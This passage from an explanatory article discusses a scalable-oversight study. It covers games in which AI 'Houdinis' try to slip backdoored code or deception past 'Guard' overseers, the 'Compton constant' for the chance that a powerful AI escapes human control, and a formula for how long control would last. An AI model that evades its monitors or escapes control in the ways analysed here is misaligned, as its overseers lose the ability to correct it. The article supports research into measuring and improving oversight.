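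Odds chess supports part of this, since people did much better against the bots when they had more time to think. Backdoor Code, one of the oversight games, already gives the Guard some extra effort by having the model judge each program five times and using the majority verdict. If a Guard is right 60% of the time and its five judgments are independent, the majority is right 68% of the time, a gain of about 63 Elo points.

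But five judgments by the same model are unlikely to be independent. If the Guard doesn't understand a trick, it may miss that trick every time. And if each judgment is right only 40% of the time, the majority of five is right only 32% of the time, even if the judgments are independent. Extra actions therefore help most when the overseer makes careless mistakes, and least when the other system does something the overseer doesn't understand. To include speed in the model, researchers would have to run the games with different numbers of actions for each side and measure how the ratings change.

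*Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026) cites the study as background but develops a different method, with formal guarantees, for supervising AI agents while they are in use. According to *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026), there is no documented case of a leading AI company using a scalable oversight protocol in production. There are therefore no public records from real use to compare with the forecasts.

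### The Compton constant

Engels and colleagues hope that chains of more realistic games could eventually be used to estimate the probability that a very powerful AI escapes human control. They call this probability the Compton constant, after the physicist Arthur Compton. In a story they describe as apocryphal, Compton supported the first nuclear test in 1945 after he and his colleagues estimated the chance of igniting the atmosphere at less than 3 in 100,000.

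A 2025 Guardian article, *AI firms warned to calculate threat of super intelligence*, puts Compton's estimate about 90 times lower, at slightly less than one in three million. It also reports that Max Tegmark, a co-author of the study, had found a 90% probability that a highly advanced AI would pose an existential threat.

In the model, the Compton constant is one minus the chain's success rate. At a 400-point gap, it would be 48% for Debate, 86.5% for Mafia, 90.0% for Backdoor Code and 90.6% for Wargames. Two of these values are close to Tegmark's figure, but they support it only weakly, because nobody has shown which of the games, if any, resembles controlling a superintelligence, or how many Arena points such a system would be ahead of its overseers.

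Other people's estimates vary even more. Engels and colleagues write that Alan Turing and Geoffrey Hinton considered loss of control the default outcome, while Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, put the risk at 10% to 20% and the AI researcher Yann LeCun considered it negligible. These are personal judgments, and the people may have had different events in mind.

### How long control would last

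Developers would probably have to oversee new systems many times. If p is the Compton constant for each attempt, τ (tau) is the time between attempts and a single failure means permanent loss of control, the probability of still being in control after a time t is

P(t) = (1 − p)^(t/τ)

The control half-life is the time at which this probability reaches 50%:

half-life = τ × ln(1/2) / ln(1 − p)

Suppose p is 1% and developers put a new system through oversight every six months. The probability of keeping control falls to 82% after ten years (20 attempts) and to 50% after about 34 years (69 attempts). Overseeing a new system only once a year would double this half-life, so Engels and colleagues suggest that policy could reduce the risk by making attempts less frequent. However, if slower releases meant larger jumps in capability, p might rise and cancel some of the benefit.

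The formula also holds p constant across generations. But p will probably rise if the capability gap grows with each generation, and it may fall if overseers learn from earlier attempts. Failures also need not be permanent, since people might notice an escape and stop it.

Uncertainty about p also affects the half-life, so a single best guess for p can be misleading even if it is a fair average. Suppose p is equally likely to be 0.1% or 10%. Their average, about 5%, gives a half-life of 13 attempts. But if we calculate the probability of keeping control separately for each value and average the results, it takes about 33 attempts to fall to 50%.

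### What a decision would require

Tegmark wants AI companies to calculate the Compton constant before they build superintelligence. PC Gamer reports that he also wants several companies to agree on a standard calculation, because this would create political pressure to act on it. An agreed method would make the companies' numbers comparable, but not accurate if every company used the same unrealistic games.

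Engels and colleagues say the most important next step is to test the model on more realistic tasks, such as the methods developers use to train their systems or to contain untrusted ones. The Houdinis should also be systems that researchers have trained to deceive, rather than ordinary models following a prompt. Researchers should also run a complete chain, in which a model overseen in one step acts as Guard in the next. This would test the assumptions about independence and trust together, and could start with weak models, where people can still check every result.

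Bowkis and colleagues propose a related test in which one team has an AI hide mistakes in research papers and another team looks for them with AI help. Researchers could also use questions that experts can answer but the overseers can't, so that the experts can tell when oversight has failed. Such tests would provide evidence about shared mistakes, which are mostly invisible in a table of win rates.

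Very low failure rates would still be hard to demonstrate. To be 95% confident that oversight fails less than once in 10,000 attempts, researchers would need about 30,000 independent attempts with no failures. The Houdinis in those attempts would have to be as capable as the system the developers want to release, and try just as hard to win. If such a system isn't safe to test, researchers would have to extrapolate from weaker ones, and the extrapolation error could easily be larger than the failure rate.
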